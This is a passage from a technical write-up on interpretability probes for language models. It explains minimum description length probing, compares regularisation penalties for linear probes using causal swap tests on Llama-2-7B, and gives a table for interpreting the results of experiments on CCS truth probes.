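Accuracy doesn't measure how much effort a probe needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0 bits when p is 1 and 1 bit when p is 0.5. Their measure also accounts for the probe itself, in one of two ways.

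The *online code* accounts for it indirectly. The sender transmits the first block of labels without compression, trains a probe on them, and uses the probe to encode the next block. The sender then retrains the probe on everything sent so far and repeats this for each later block. If a probe needs many examples to predict well, the early blocks take more bits to send. The table shows an invented example with 600 questions and two calibrated probes that end with the same accuracy.

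| Questions sent | Linear: accuracy | Linear: bits | Multilayer: accuracy | Multilayer: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–75 | No probe yet | 75 | No probe yet | 75 |
| 76–150 | 80% | 54 | 65% | 70 |
| 151–300 | 85% | 91 | 75% | 122 |
| 301–600 | 88% | 159 | 88% | 159 |
| Total | | 379 | | 426 |

The *variational code* charges for the weights directly. Training finds a probability distribution β over the weights θ that minimises

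KL(β‖α) − average over β of [sum of log₂ p(label | activation, θ)]

Here α is a distribution fixed in advance, and KL measures how far β departs from it, in bits. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Weights that needn't be precise take fewer bits, and training removes units that take more bits to encode than they save on the labels.

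Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, which assigns random labels to words. On ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, a multilayer probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the variational code needed 267,000 bits for the random labels and 163,000 for the real ones. The probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each. After training, 33 and 49 units remained for the real labels, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

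The description length results were also stable. Across ten probes of different sizes and depths on the same layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Which of two ELMo layers had the higher accuracy changed between seeds, while their description lengths remained clearly different.

Description length can't replace the CCS loss because it requires labels, but it can help to examine what a CCS probe has found. A researcher could treat the probe's answers as labels and measure how many bits a new supervised probe needs to learn them. If it needs almost as many bits as it would for random answers, the CCS probe has probably memorised an arbitrary labelling. Needing few bits doesn't indicate truth, because the presence of a planted word might take even fewer bits to learn.

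Applying the formula directly to a CCS probe's probabilities would mostly measure calibration. If the probe gives a correct answer a probability of 0.01, that answer adds 6.6 bits to the total, so a few confident errors could dominate it.

### Does the language model use the direction?

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, come close to the controlled experiment needed to compare regularisation penalties. They kept the activations and the target fixed and varied only the penalty on a linear regression probe, then tested whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's output.

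One test used people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. For example, given one person born in the 1920s and another born in the 1980s, the test replaced the component of the first person's activation along the probe's direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, the decade it predicts for the first person should move towards the 1980s. For comparison, the last row shows a direction trained on the results of such swaps.

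| Direction | Error of the probe | Error after the swap | Angle to the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction did no better than leaving the model alone. The reason follows from a formula for the probe's weight on each principal component of the activations:

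weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here λ is the penalty and n is the number of texts. Suppose two components are unrelated to birth year and have variances of 10 and 0.001. With 8,000 texts, both will have a small covariance with birth year by chance. Without a penalty, the second component typically gets 100 times as much weight as the first, because the formula divides by the variance. With λ = 10,000, the best value in the experiment, the second gets less than a tenth as much weight as the first.

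The unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people, so an ordinary test set would have revealed the problem. A test set would not have revealed it in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one, even though changes along the unpenalised probe's direction still had almost no effect on the output.

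This is good evidence that accuracy alone can select the wrong penalty. Emneby and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers regression on continuous targets and that they tested only one large model. The test also needs labels, because it compares the output with known birth years. For a truth probe, the equivalent test would check whether the model's answer changes from "Yes" to "No". A probe that tracks what the model is about to output might also pass, so this test should be used alongside the planted rival.

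### Reading the results

The table lists patterns that the experiment could produce. Each reading assumes that the difference is larger than chance would explain.

| Pattern | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The multilayer probe has lower training loss, equal accuracy on unmodified texts and more runs that find the rival | The hidden layer makes the rival easier to reach and doesn't help with truth. Prefer the linear probe. |
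| The multilayer probe has lower training loss and higher test loss, with equal accuracy | It has overfitted its probabilities but not its answers. Try more decay or more questions. |
| The architectures differ without decay and match with strong decay | The hidden layer does harm only when nothing restrains it. |
| Stronger decay leads to more runs that find the rival, in both architectures | The rival varies more than truth in the activations. Change the normalisation before the penalty. |
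| Runs of one design find different features at the same loss | The loss can't choose between the features. Keeping the lowest-loss run won't help. |
| Two designs have equal accuracy on truth, but agree no more than independent errors would predict | They probably rely on different features. Examine the questions on which they disagree. |
| Accuracy is the same, but one design has a lower Brier score | The designs differ in calibration, which rescaling may fix. |
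| All designs are close to the random probe and far below the supervised ceiling | Training has found little that a random direction lacks. Check the layer and the normalisation. |
| All designs, including the random probe, are close to the ceiling | Truth is too prominent for the dataset to separate the designs. Use a harder one. |
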